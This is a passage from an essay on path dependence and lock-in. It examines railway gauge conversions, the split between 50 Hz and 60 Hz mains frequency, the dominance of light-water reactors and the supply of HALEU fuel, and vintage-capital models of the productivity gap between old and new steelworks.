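The conversion was cheap because most of a railway's original cost lies in the roadbed, which did not have to change. It was also easier to organise than most conversions, since the Southern railways and steamship companies already belonged to a price-fixing cartel. The railways planned the change through the cartel, and its high prices helped them recover what they had spent.

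Gross used the cartel's records to measure the effect on freight. He compared rail and steamship traffic on 52 routes from northern ports to southern cities, before and after the change. A break of gauge adds the same cost to a short journey as to a long one, so its removal should matter most on short routes. On the shortest quarter of the routes, the railways' share of traffic rose from 40 to 56 per cent. On the longest quarter it fell from 23 to 19 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. The gain shrank with distance and disappeared at roughly 700 to 750 miles.

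Total freight grew no faster on short routes than on long ones. Shippers got better service, but the cartel left its prices almost unchanged. Without a cartel, competition might have passed the savings on to customers and increased trade, so the study probably understates what compatibility can achieve. Its design would also miss any growth that was equal on short and long routes. The finding that traffic moved from ships to trains is still convincing, because the two had followed similar trends before the conversion.

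### Gauge in 2026

Few countries could repeat the Southern conversion now. Modern concrete sleepers fix the position of both rails, and a busy network cannot easily close while crews convert all the track at once. Spain has been fitting sleepers that can hold the rails at either gauge during routine maintenance, which spreads the cost of a possible later conversion. Puffert cites an old estimate of $5 billion for converting the whole Spanish network. Spain built its high-speed lines mostly to standard gauge and now runs trains whose wheel spacing changes as they roll slowly through a special installation. Sliding wheels had failed on the Grand Trunk but became reliable a century later.

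Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave governments a military reason to change gauge. A European Union regulation that took effect in 2024 makes standard gauge the default for new lines on the most important parts of the network, with exemptions, and requires countries with other gauges to study converting existing lines. Finland's gauge is 89 mm wider than standard. Trains between northern Finland and northern Sweden resumed in August 2026 after 38 years, but as Bye reports in *After 38 years* (2026), passengers have to change trains at the Swedish border town of Haparanda.

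Finland intends to keep its own gauge and build standard-gauge track beside it, because converting the northern lines outright would cut them off from the south. In *Eurooppalaiseen raideleveyteen siirtyminen Pohjois-Suomessa, pääselvitys*, a study for the Finnish Transport Infrastructure Agency, Haapamäki, Krause and Kuivalainen (2025) estimated the cost at about €3.2 billion for the northern lines they examined. They found that every option had a negative benefit-cost ratio. The yearly savings on transport were smaller than drawbacks such as the cost of maintaining two systems and the emissions from building, so the project would be a net loss even if construction were free. They left out the value of moving troops and equipment between Finland, Sweden and Norway, which is the government's main reason for the plan.

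A smaller version, Rail Nordica, would run from the border to Kemi, Oulu and Rovaniemi. In the presentation *The European track gauge in Finland*, Kuukasjärvi (2026), an adviser at the transport ministry, puts its cost at €1.5 billion and says construction could start in 2028. The government granted €20 million in 2025 to plan the stretch to Kemi. According to Saarela (2026), in *Rail Nordican edistäminen pääsee hyvin alkuun*, it has since authorised another €46 million to extend the planning to Oulu and Rovaniemi.

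Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are also adding a second network to the one they inherited from the Russian Empire and the Soviet Union. Rail Baltica, a new standard-gauge line of about 870 km from Tallinn to the Polish border, was estimated in 2017 to cost €5.8 billion. By 2024 the project's own estimate had risen to €23.8 billion. Most of that pays for a fast new railway with its own bridges and stations, so it is a poor measure of the cost of a gauge difference. Ukraine opened a 22 km standard-gauge line from the border at Chop to Uzhhorod in 2025, but the rest of its network remains almost entirely on the Soviet gauge.

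All these projects at first increase the variety of equipment in use. Finland would need wheelsets, sleepers and a depot for each gauge while both remain in use. A designer starting with no railway would avoid this duplication. Itärata's *East Railway study* found no significant difference between the gauges in the cost of designing and building a proposed new line east of Helsinki.

### What physics requires of mains frequency

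A train crossing from Finland to Sweden would also go from a 50 Hz overhead electricity supply to a 16.7 Hz one. Several countries chose the lower frequency for their railways before the First World War because the commutator motors of early electric locomotives sparked badly at 50 Hz. The carbon brushes in these motors briefly short-circuited each coil as it turned, and the alternating field induced a voltage in that coil that rose with frequency.

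Lighting, by contrast, needs a higher frequency. The power reaching a lamp peaks twice in each cycle, so a 25 Hz supply gives it 50 pulses a second. A thin filament cools enough between pulses for people to see the flicker. At 50 Hz there are 100 pulses a second, and the light looks steady.

Transformers also need more iron at low frequencies. For a given voltage and number of turns of wire, the magnetic flux in the core is inversely proportional to frequency, so a 25 Hz transformer needs about twice the core area of a 50 Hz one. Aircraft use 400 Hz because it makes their transformers and motors much lighter.

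High frequencies make it harder to transmit power over long distances. A power line's opposition to changes in current, called reactance, is proportional to frequency. The most power that a long line can carry is roughly its voltage squared divided by its reactance, so a line limited to 600 megawatts at 50 Hz could carry 500 at 60 Hz and only 75 at 400 Hz. Losses in the wire also rise with frequency, because the current concentrates near the surface of the conductor. In a transformer, each cycle of magnetising the iron core wastes some energy, so at the same flux the core wastes more per second at a higher frequency.

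Mains frequency fixes the speed of most motors and generators. The magnetic field in a motor turns at 120 times the frequency divided by the number of magnetic poles, in revolutions per minute. In the 1880s the American manufacturer Westinghouse supplied lighting at 133⅓ Hz. At that frequency, a two-pole motor would turn at about 8,000 revolutions per minute, and a 400-revolution motor would need 40 poles. At 60 Hz, a 400-revolution motor needs 18 poles. Westinghouse moved to 60 Hz when it began to sell motors as well as lighting.

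These requirements rule out 10 Hz for lighting and 400 Hz for a national grid, but they favour neither 50 Hz nor 60 Hz. Transformers are somewhat smaller at 60 Hz, while long lines carry somewhat more power at 50 Hz. Large economies have run well on each for over a century. Physics limits both gauge and frequency to a range of workable values, and the choice within that range is a result of history.

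### Japan's two frequencies

Tokyo's electric company bought 50 Hz generators from the German firm AEG in 1895. Soon afterwards Osaka's company bought 60 Hz machines from the American firm General Electric. Their lines were hundreds of kilometres apart, so neither company had a reason to consult the other. Smaller companies joined one system or the other, and the two systems eventually met along a boundary that runs roughly from the Fuji River, west of Tokyo, to Itoigawa on the Sea of Japan.

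Alternating-current grids can connect directly only if they run at the same frequency and in step. Otherwise, power must pass through a converter station, which turns it into direct current and then into alternating current at the other grid's frequency. Japan opened its first converter station, at Sakuma, in 1965. By March 2011, three stations could carry a total of about 1 gigawatt (GW) between the two halves of the country, while national peak demand was well over 150 GW.

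The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut the capacity available to Tokyo's utility from about 52 GW to 31 GW. Three days later, the utility expected demand of 41 GW and began rolling blackouts. Utilities in western Japan had power to spare, but the frequency converters could cover at most a tenth of the 10 GW shortfall. The frequency split made the shortage worse but did not cause it, and even the converter capacity now planned would have left most of the shortfall uncovered.

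Japan raised converter capacity to 1.2 GW in 2013 and 2.1 GW in 2021, and plans to reach 3 GW by March 2028. Planners estimate that the last 0.9 GW will cost about ¥175 billion. Japan's industry ministry estimated in 2012 that moving the whole country to one frequency would cost the utilities about ¥10 trillion, then around $125 billion, for new generators, transformers and other equipment. That figure excludes equipment that factories and households would have to replace. The new converters bring some of the benefit of a single grid for less than 2 per cent of the ministry's estimate, which is a good reason for Japan to keep both frequencies.

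Unlike Japan, Ontario unified its mains frequency. Its first large power stations, at Niagara Falls, produced 25 Hz, a compromise that suited heavy industrial machinery better than lamps. After the Second World War the province's lights still flickered, its appliances cost more than standard American ones, and it could not easily exchange power with neighbours on 60 Hz. Between 1949 and 1959 the public utility converted southern Ontario to 60 Hz district by district, replacing or rewinding the motors in customers' refrigerators, washing machines and factories. The work cost about C$350 million. Ontario gained more from converting than Japan would, because 25 Hz, unlike 50 Hz, is at the edge of the usable range for a general supply.

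### What the splits add to the supply web

A second standard adds versions of existing equipment and devices for joining the two systems. It adds almost no materials.

| | Second gauge | Second frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Extra versions | Axles, bogies, sleepers, parts of switches | Large turbines and generators, some motors and transformers |
| Gateways | Bogie hoists, adjustable wheelsets, track with three or four rails | Converter stations |
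| Dual-standard equipment | Trains that change gauge | Trains and appliances that accept 50 and 60 Hz |
| Needed in any case | Rail steel, brakes, signals, bridges | Copper, aluminium, magnetic steel, insulation, switchgear |

A second railway gauge requires few extra versions of parts. In nineteenth-century North America, according to Puffert, vehicles for different gauges often differed only in their bogies. Designs varied more within the standard gauge than between it and the broader gauges. In an invented example, a railway uses 2,000 kinds of part, 40 of which depend on the gauge. Adding a second gauge raises the count to 2,040, and a bogie exchange that needs ten more kinds raises it to 2,050. A country with two networks therefore does not need twice the variety, though it may still pay for a great deal of duplicate track, which increases the amount of equipment rather than the number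 of kinds.

Mains frequency affects more of the equipment than railway gauge does. The largest steam and gas turbines usually drive two-pole generators, so they turn at 3,000 revolutions a minute for 50 Hz and 3,600 for 60 Hz. Manufacturers therefore design two families of machine, often by enlarging one to make the other. Even a simple fan or pump turns a fifth faster on 60 Hz than on 50 Hz. The power it needs rises with the cube of its speed, so it needs about 73 per cent more, and a motor with little spare capacity can overheat.

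Manufacturers can often avoid making two versions of a product by using more material. A transformer designed for 50 Hz will generally work at 60 Hz, although it contains more iron than it needs at that frequency, so one model can serve all of Japan. Many modern appliances instead convert the mains supply to direct current and generate whatever frequency their motors need. Trains on the high-speed line from Tokyo to Kanazawa carry equipment that accepts both frequencies, because the line crosses the boundary between them.

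A system designed from scratch with one gauge and one frequency would not need the extra versions of equipment or the gateways. It would still need the mines, steelworks, rolling mills, copper refineries and turbine factories, because both 50 Hz and 60 Hz grids depend on them. The industry that makes the high-power silicon switches used in converter stations would also remain, because solar plants, electric trains and variable-speed motors use the same kind of component.

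## The light-water reactor and its rivals

Railways of different gauges use the same steel, but different types of nuclear reactor need different materials and different plants to make those materials. If path dependence led to the wrong reactor, it may also have led to a longer supply web. The dominant type is the light-water reactor, which cools its fuel with ordinary water. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025), 351 of the world's 417 operating reactors at the end of 2024 were light-water designs, and they made up 90 per cent of total capacity. Another 62 reactors were under construction, of which 56 were light-water designs.

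### Three ways to sustain a chain reaction

Most reactors get their heat by splitting atoms of uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Each split releases two or three neutrons, and on average one of them must split another atom to keep the reaction going. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material whose light atoms slow neutrons by colliding with them. Ordinary water is a good moderator, but its hydrogen absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to sustain the reaction. A light-water reactor therefore needs enriched uranium, typically with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235.

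Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen that absorbs far fewer neutrons. Pure graphite also absorbs few neutrons, so a reactor with either moderator can run on natural uranium. Canada chose heavy water, while Britain and France chose graphite cooled by carbon dioxide gas. None of them had enrichment plants on the American scale in the early 1950s, and Britain and France also wanted reactors that could make plutonium for weapons.

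### The Navy's head start

The economist Robin Cowan used this history in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) to illustrate the theory of competition under increasing returns. He argued that light water won largely because the US Navy adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was entrenched.

Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's programme, needed a compact reactor that crews could maintain at sea. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, sailed in January 1955 with a pressurised-water reactor (PWR), a light-water design that keeps the water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The second, *Seawolf*, had a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, but its steam system leaked and the Navy soon replaced the reactor with a PWR. For the first large American civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, Rickover's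 team and Westinghouse adapted a reactor planned for an aircraft carrier. The plant started up in December 1957, produced 60 megawatts and cost $72.5 million.

Public money supported the nuclear industry as a whole. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about a fifth of all federal research spending just after the war, and that power reactors took around 40 per cent of the commission's research budget. A law limiting owners' liability for accidents may have been worth as much as this reactor research funding. Both the funding and the law also covered rival designs, so only part of this support favoured light-water reactors.

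The light-water reactor broke through commercially in December 1963, when General Electric sold the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey at a fixed price low enough to compete with coal. General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants on similar terms and lost heavily on them. American utilities ordered about fifty reactors in 1966 and 1967. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that the owner of a better technology can pay early users to adopt it. General Electric and Westinghouse made such payments through their losses, for a technology that already had the Navy's support.

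The number of power stations fits Cowan's account less well. Britain opened its first gas-cooled station, Calder Hall, 14 months before Shippingport started up. By the end of 1965 Britain had 20 gas-cooled reactors on the grid, out of 47 reactors of all types worldwide, by the IAEA's count. If each reactor were one adopter in Arthur's model, gas-cooled reactors would have had a strong lead, which they then lost. Cowan's explanation therefore requires light water to have led in engineering effort and money, including the Navy's, rather than in power stations. Fuel supply probably helped light water as well. The United States had three huge enrichment plants for its weapons programme, and as military demand fell in the 1960s, they could supply power stations without the need for new plants.

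The United States also tried alternatives to light water. The IAEA's list of closed reactors includes a sodium-graphite plant at Hallam, Nebraska, which closed in 1964, a heavy-water plant in South Carolina, which closed in 1967, and a helium-cooled plant at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, which closed in 1974. Their short lives count against the idea that light water won only because nobody tried anything else. But each was a small first attempt, and learning by doing comes from building a design repeatedly.

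France also abandoned gas-graphite reactors for PWRs in 1969, although it had working gas-graphite reactors of its own. All 57 of its operating reactors are now PWRs. A buyer in 1969 had good reason to choose the design that American firms had spent years improving, whether or not it would have been the best if all the designs had been developed equally.

### What each design needs upstream

All three designs need uranium mines, steelworks, cement, turbines, generators and control instruments. They differ in the following ways:

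| | Light water | Canadian heavy water | British and French gas-graphite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Enriched uranium | Natural uranium | Natural uranium, later enriched in Britain |
| Special plants | Uranium conversion and enrichment | Heavy-water production | Very pure graphite, plus reprocessing for the early fuel |
| Pressure container | One thick steel vessel, usually forged | Several hundred zirconium-alloy tubes | Welded steel vessel, later prestressed concrete |
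| Cooling equipment | Water pumps, and steam generators in a PWR | Heavy-water pumps, steam generators, leak recovery | Gas blowers and large boilers |
| Fuel casing | Zirconium alloy | Zirconium alloy | Magnesium alloy, later stainless steel in Britain |

Enrichment begins by combining uranium with fluorine to make a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Centrifuges then separate the slightly lighter molecules that contain uranium-235. Each kilogram of enriched uranium requires (p − w)/(f − w) kilograms of natural uranium, where p, f and w are the percentages of uranium-235 in the enriched uranium, the natural uranium and the waste. For fuel at 4.5 per cent and waste at 0.25 per cent, that is (4.5 − 0.25)/(0.711 − 0.25), or about 9.2 kilograms.

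A PWR's vessel has to hold water at about 155 times atmospheric pressure, so its steel walls are about 20 cm thick, and only a few forges in the world can make the largest pieces. The Canadian design avoids the need for such a vessel by putting the fuel in separate pressurized tubes about 10 cm wide, which a country without a giant forge can make.

Heavy-water reactors can avoid enrichment, but heavy water is hard to produce. Only about one hydrogen atom in 6,500 is deuterium, so a heavy-water plant has to process enormous quantities of ordinary water. Canada's plants did this by passing water and hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, through tall towers at two temperatures. A typical 700-megawatt Canadian reactor holds about 460 tonnes of heavy water. It loses little of this in operation, so Canada could close its last production plant in the 1990s and rely on its stock, though a growing fleet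 would need such plants again.

For the same heat, the Canadian design needs about 28 per cent less mined uranium than the PWR, but nearly seven times as much finished fuel. A tonne of PWR fuel takes 9.2 tonnes of natural uranium to make and gives about 50 gigawatt-days of heat. A Canadian reactor gets about 7.5 gigawatt-days from each tonne of natural uranium, or 69 from 9.2 tonnes. These differences do not affect how many kinds of plant the supply web contains.

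The early gas-graphite reactor probably needed the fewest special inputs, since it required no enrichment, heavy water, zirconium or giant forgings. But it was very large for its output, and its magnesium-clad fuel corroded in storage ponds, so Britain built plants to reprocess it. Britain's second design, the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), ran hotter to produce more electricity from the same heat. Magnesium cladding could not survive those temperatures, so engineers used stainless steel. Steel absorbs more neutrons, so the uranium fuel had to be enriched. The search for efficiency, rather than lock-in, added these inputs.

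A designer starting without enrichment plants would have a stronger reason to choose natural uranium than an American utility had in 1963. But this choice would reduce industrial variety only slightly, because the designer would need heavy water or reactor-grade graphite instead of enrichment, and would still need the rest of the power station.

### Was a rival better?

Cowan wrote that light water "is considered inferior to other technologies". A later blog essay, *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), goes further and treats it as fact that light water blocked safer and more economical designs.

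Good evidence for that claim would come from one utility building both types in the same years under the same safety rules. The comparison would have to include the full cost of the electricity, including enrichment or heavy water, major repairs and decommissioning. Since designs improve with practice, it should also compare the twentieth heavy-water reactor with the twentieth light-water one. No such test has taken place, and operating records are a rough substitute.

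The most common measure is the load factor, which is a reactor's actual output as a percentage of what it would produce at full power all year. The IAEA gives these averages for 2022 to 2024:

| Reactor type | Load factor (%) | Planned losses (%) | Forced loss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurised light water | 81.0 | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| Boiling light water | 91.4 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Pressurised heavy water | 74.1 | 21.5 | 3.1 |
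| Gas-cooled | 71.3 | 16.8 | 8.7 |

Heavy-water reactors look worse than PWRs mainly because of planned losses of output. The IAEA still counts a reactor as operational during a long refurbishment, and Canadian utilities were then replacing worn pressure tubes at several large units. Heavy-water reactors lost no more output to breakdowns than PWRs did. Those below 600 megawatts had a load factor of 81.5 per cent, about the same as the PWR average, which is low because France shut many reactors in 2022 to check for cracked pipes. Differences between countries also affect the figures, since 31 of the 43 boiling-water reactors are American and all the gas-cooled reactors are ageing British AGRs.

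The designs ranked differently in earlier decades. In the 1980s Canadian reactors were among the world's best performers, partly because they could refuel without shutting down. In 1997 Ontario's utility decided to take seven of them out of service after finding serious management problems. Average performance across the world's reactors improved most in the 1980s and 1990s, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). A comparison made when Cowan was writing would therefore have favoured heavy water more than one made now would.

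Britain's first generation of gas-cooled reactors did poorly. Eight of them averaged a lifetime load factor of 58.6 per cent up to 2004, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Nuclear reactor performance by vendors*. The AGRs that followed had mixed results. Output figures in EDF's *The Group, its strategy and activities* and *Universal Registration Document 2021* imply that the AGRs ran at about 61 per cent of capacity from 2018 to 2021, against 79 per cent for Sizewell B, Britain's only PWR. Excluding Dungeness B, which produced no power after 2018, raises the AGR figure to about 69 per cent. The two newest AGR stations, Heysham 2 and Torness, reached 81 per cent.

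Hansard's *gas cooled nuclear generating stations* records that in 1968 the government expected the AGRs to average a 75 per cent load factor over their lives. Heysham 2 has roughly met that forecast. New Energy World's *UK nuclear generation record set in Lancashire* (2026) reports that it had generated 311 terawatt-hours in 37 years, which is about 77 per cent of what its present capacity could have produced. So Britain eventually built good AGRs, but only in the last two of seven stations. The design still has a lasting weakness, because operators cannot replace its boilers or graphite core, whereas they can replace a Canadian reactor's pressure tubes or a PWR's steam generators.

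Construction costs are harder to compare. Dungeness B, the first commercial AGR, was ordered in 1965 and first produced electricity 18 years later. The Darlington heavy-water station in Ontario cost C$14.4 billion, more than three times its early estimate. Light-water projects have overrun just as badly. The two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion, and the French reactor at Flamanville cost about four times its first budget.

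The choices of countries that built both types are more informative. China completed two Canadian heavy-water reactors in 2002 and 2003, on time and within budget, and South Korea built four. Both countries then concentrated on PWRs, of which China now operates 54 and South Korea 23. India concentrated on heavy water instead after its 1974 nuclear test led to restrictions on its access to foreign fuel and technology, and 18 of its 20 operating reactors are of that type. These decisions suggest that heavy water is a workable alternative with a particular advantage where enriched uranium is scarce, but not that the world gave up a clearly better reactor. Even if it did, nobody could have known in 1955, so the mistake would be second-degree rather than third-degree path dependence.

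### The fuel supply for new designs

Companies now developing alternatives to light-water reactors face a fuel problem because many of their designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). HALEU contains between 5 and 20 per cent uranium-235, while ordinary light-water fuel contains less than 5 per cent. Small cores benefit from the richer fuel because they lose more neutrons through their surfaces, and reactors that use fast neutrons need a higher concentration of uranium-235.

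Until 2022 the only commercial supplier of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) was Russian. TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, said in December 2022 that the lack of this fuel would delay the reactor by at least two years. Centrus began producing HALEU in Ohio in 2023, with 16 centrifuges that could make about 900 kg a year. The US government has estimated that developers will need more than 40 tonnes by 2030, which the Ohio plant would take over forty years to make at that rate.

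Physics is a small part of the difficulty of supplying richer fuel for the new designs. If the waste contains 0.25 per cent uranium-235, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent takes about 6.9 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A kilogram at 19.75 per cent takes about 41. But the richer fuel contains over four times as much uranium-235, so the work per kilogram of uranium-235 rises by only about 36 per cent, and the same kind of centrifuge can do it. The new designs lack enough licensed enrichment capacity, plants that turn the enriched gas into suitable fuel, and containers approved to carry it.

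Suppliers hesitated to build these without orders, and reactor buyers hesitated to order without fuel, much as offices and typists had each depended on the other's choice of keyboard. Long-term contracts are beginning to break the deadlock. World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment* (2026) reports that Centrus is to supply fuel for up to five of Oklo's sodium-cooled plants from 2029. Its *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract* (2026) reports that Antares, another reactor developer, will make advance payments that help to finance Centrus's expansion. In January 2026 the US government awarded $900 million each to Centrus and a newer company, General Matter, for HALEU production. The two awards equal about 5 per cent of the cost of the two Vogtle reactors, a modest entry cost for a whole industry but too much for a company planning one small plant.

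Each design also needs its own supplies. High-temperature gas reactors use uranium grains coated in layers of carbon and silicon carbide. X-energy is building a factory in Tennessee to make this fuel and has hired Centrus to enrich the uranium, as World Nuclear News' *X-Energy and Centrus sign HALEU supply agreement* (2026) reports. Kairos Power is building a test reactor nearby that uses similar fuel but cools it with molten salt. The salt contains beryllium and lithium, and almost all of one lithium isotope must be removed because that isotope absorbs neutrons. Terrestrial Energy has avoided part of the problem by designing a molten-salt reactor that uses uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, which existing plants can supply.

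China operates a high-temperature gas reactor and Russia operates two sodium-cooled ones, so a determined state can build the supply web for a new design. If it also keeps its light-water reactors, the new supply web adds to the variety of its economy. Even a designer with no existing plants would save little by choosing sodium. Sodium-cooled reactors work at close to atmospheric pressure, so they do not need a thick forged vessel, but they do need very pure sodium, equipment to keep it away from air and water, and more highly enriched fuel than light-water reactors use.

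## Old and new steelworks: why average plants lag the best

Britain kept running its gas-cooled reactors for decades after choosing a light-water design for its next station, because running a finished reactor costs much less than building a new one. Steelworks, paper mills and cement kilns also last for decades. Economists call such equipment vintage capital, because each plant keeps roughly the technique of the year it was built. When techniques improve, the average plant therefore performs worse than the newest. Even a perfectly run industry would have this gap, so it isn't necessarily a sign of inertia or waste.

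### When an old plant should close

In *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960), the Australian economist W. E. G. Salter explained the gap between average and best plants. As Harcourt describes the argument in *The Systemic Downside of Flexible Labour Market Regimes*, modern and outdated plants can sell the same product side by side because they have to cover different costs. The owner of an old plant cannot recover the money already spent on it, so it is worth running as long as the price covers operating costs such as wages, fuel and materials. An investor will build a new plant only if the expected price also covers the cost of the capital, including a normal profit.

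Suppose an old steelworks has an operating cost of 80 per tonne and a new one has an operating cost of 50. Whether the old works survives depends on the capital cost of the new one:

| Cost per tonne | Expensive capital | Cheap capital |
|---|---|---|
| New plant, operating | 50 | 50 |
| New plant, capital | 40 | 25 |
| New plant, total | 90 | 75 |
| Old plant, operating | 80 | 80 |
| What happens to the old plant | Stays open | Closes |

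When capital is expensive, nobody builds until the price reaches 90. If demand grows enough to need new plants, the price settles there, and the old works keeps running alongside them, earning 10 per tonne above its operating costs, a surplus economists call a quasi-rent. When capital is cheap, investors keep building until the price falls to 75, and the old works closes because it would lose 5 on every tonne.

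Even with identical machines, the amount investors must recover per tonne depends on the percentage they need each year to cover interest and wear. If a works costs 400 for each tonne of yearly capacity, they must recover 40 per tonne at 10 per cent, but only 25 at 6.25 per cent.

With capital at 40, keeping the old plant is efficient. Replacing it would raise the industry's average productivity, but the country would spend 90 per tonne to save 80. Førsund and Hjalmarsson (2008), in *Dynamic Analysis of Structural Change and Productivity Measurement*, add that society generally gains from running a plant with a positive quasi-rent even if its owner cannot repay the loans, so the plant may change hands but should not close. A clean-sheet designer would have no old plant to run and would pay the full 90 for every tonne. The resulting industry would perform better on average than the existing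 one, but its steel would cost more to make from then on.

Wages also affect how long a plant lasts. Suppose the old works uses four hours of labour per tonne, the new one uses one hour, and each spends 40 on materials and fuel. At a wage of 10, their operating costs are 80 and 50, as before. If the wage rises to 15, the old works costs 100 to run, more than the 95 total cost of a new one, assuming the new one's capital cost stays at 40. The old works therefore closes. If labour were free, the old works would cost 40 and the new one 80, and the old works would stay open unless free labour also made new plants much cheaper to build.

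Salter thought wages helped explain why American industry was more productive than British industry. *Endogenous Growth Theory in a Vintage Capital Model* (Bardhan and Priale, 1996) quotes a passage from his book noting that British study teams had found the best plants in the two countries comparable. But Britain had a longer "tail" of outdated plants. High American wages made old plants unprofitable sooner.

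The rule leads to an efficient result only if prices and wages reflect real costs. Salter warned against letting a struggling industry pay lower wages than others on the grounds that it could not afford more, since this would keep outdated plants open and keep workers whom growing industries could use. A subsidy can do the same. In the example with cheap capital, a subsidy of 10 per tonne would cut the old plant's operating cost to 70, so the plant would stay open even though replacing it would save money.

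An owner who keeps an old plant because switching would cost more than it gained still meets the definition of lock-in. But this is the harmless, first-degree kind of path dependence, and it fades as equipment wears out. A steelmaker replacing a worn-out furnace can choose a new type without asking competitors to do the same, whereas a railway that changes its gauge alone cuts itself off from its neighbours. Steelmakers have less freedom within a single site, because a new blast furnace has to suit the steel furnaces next to it. Jerome (1934), in *Changes in Mechanization in Selected Manufacturing Industries*, reports that by 1931 American steelworks used nearly 97 per cent of their steelmaking iron in the plant that had produced it, mostly while it was still molten.

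### Johansen's and Solow's versions

The Norwegian economist Leif Johansen turned Salter's account into a formal model, which economists call putty-clay. A firm can choose among many combinations of labour, energy and equipment before it builds a plant, as if shaping putty, but afterwards the proportions are fixed, like fired clay. If the plant needs a₁ hours of labour and a₂ units of energy per tonne, at prices q₁ and q₂, it should close when the price of steel falls below q₁a₁ + q₂a₂. Since a₁ and a₂ are fixed, only price changes can make the plant obsolete.

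Because the proportions are permanent, a firm that expects wages to rise will build a more automated works than today's wages would justify. Førsund and Hjalmarsson show that investors may be disappointed, since their new capacity lowers the price on which they based their plans. Johansen thought the best way to test the model was to inspect the equipment and talk to engineers.

The standard growth equation assumed that technical progress improves old and new plants equally. Robert Solow, an American economist, complained in 1960 that such progress "floats down from the outside", so that the rate of investment has no effect on how quickly techniques improve (quoted in Diewert 2013). He built vintage models to correct this flaw. In these models, progress arrives in new machines, so an economy that invests more gets it sooner.

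These models imply a large gap between average and best plants even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the labour productivity of the newest plant rises by 3 per cent a year, plants last 30 years, and the industry has equal capacity of every age. The oldest plant then needs 2.4 times as much labour per tonne as the newest, and the whole industry needs about 60 per cent more than it would if every plant were new. If plants last 15 years, the excess falls to about 26 per cent. In both cases, someone who saw only the productivity figures could not tell whether the gap came from old plants or bad management.

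### American blast furnaces

Salter's best-known evidence comes from American blast furnaces, which smelt ore into pig iron, the raw material for steel. In 1911 the best plants made about 0.31 tons of iron per hour of labour, while the industry averaged 0.14. By 1926 the best plants had reached 0.57 and the average had risen to 0.30, still slightly below what the best plants had achieved in 1911.

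Carlsson (1975) chose pig iron for such a comparison in *Scale and Performance of Blast Furnaces in Five Countries* because new techniques had hardly changed its quality, so nearly all improvement shows up as a saving in inputs. By Jerome's figures, the average American furnace made 54 tons a day in 1884 and 584 tons in 1930, but needed about 116 workers in 1884 and about 120 in 1929. Most of the gain in output per worker came from larger furnaces run harder. A manager could not get it by reorganising the crew of a small furnace, which may be why old furnaces could not match new ones.

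However, a blast furnace's technology is not entirely fixed once it is built. Some of the advances that Jerome describes, such as machines for unloading ore and casting iron, could work alongside an existing furnace, so an old plant could be more modern than its construction date suggested.

Rolling mills changed more abruptly. In 1927 an American firm introduced a mill that rolled steel into sheets in one continuous process. Each could do the work of 40 or 50 hand-operated mills, yet about 1,400 of the old mills remained in 1929. Their owners had already paid for them, and a new mill made sense only for a firm that could sell more than 400,000 tons of sheet a year.

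### How far apart plants are

Labour productivity can exaggerate progress because a firm may save labour by using more machinery. Economists therefore often prefer total factor productivity (TFP), which is output divided by a weighted combination of all the inputs. Syverson ranked plants by TFP in each narrowly defined American manufacturing industry. On average, the plant at the 90th percentile produced 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs.

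That ratio compares a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity with one at the 10th. If the spread is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the better plant is about 1.39 times as productive as the median plant (the square root of 1.92). Raising the median plant to the 90th percentile would then save about 28 per cent of its inputs per unit of output. The true saving may be smaller, since plants in one industry may make goods of different quality and fill in their returns with varying care.

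The spread looks much wider in China and India. Hsieh's *Productivity Issues and Economic Growth* compares plants by revenue productivity, which is what a plant earns per unit of combined labour and capital. It gives a ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles of 1.9 for the United States, 5.6 for China and 5.7 for India. If labour and capital could move freely, they would go to the plants where they earned most, and those plants would expand and lower their prices until the differences shrank. A wide spread is therefore a sign that something, such as cheap credit for state-owned firms, is keeping labour and capital in the wrong plants, rather than a measure of how old the machines are.

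In *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, Hsieh and Klenow (2008) calculated that TFP would rise by 30 to 50 per cent in China and 40 to 60 per cent in India if labour and capital moved between plants until the spread was as narrow as in the United States. China could therefore have produced the same output with 23 to 33 per cent less input, and India with 29 to 38 per cent less, using only techniques their plants already had.

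These estimates are probably too high. Rotemberg and White (2017) discuss how errors in the data can look like inputs in the wrong plants. If a clerk records 10 workers instead of 100, the plant appears far more productive than it is, and the calculation moves workers into it. Only checking the returns can rule out such errors. If they are more common in Indian data than in American data, they also distort the comparison.

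Even accurate figures would not show how much of the spread in productivity comes from old equipment. *What Determines Productivity?* examines the American and Canadian iron-ore mines that supply the steelworks, after demand collapsed in the early 1980s. Labour productivity had changed little in the previous decade, but it doubled within a few years, and the productivity of materials rose by more than half. Most of the improvement came from changes in work practices. The mines had been producing well below what their existing equipment allowed, and Salter's rule cannot justify that part of the gap.

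### Minimills

American steelmaking shows both kinds of improvement. A traditional integrated works turns ore into iron in a blast furnace, then refines the iron into steel. A minimill skips the first stage by melting scrap in an electric furnace, so it can be much smaller. In *Reallocation and Technology*, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2013) followed individual American plants from 1963 to 2002 and attributed a third of the industry's productivity growth to minimills taking over output from integrated works.

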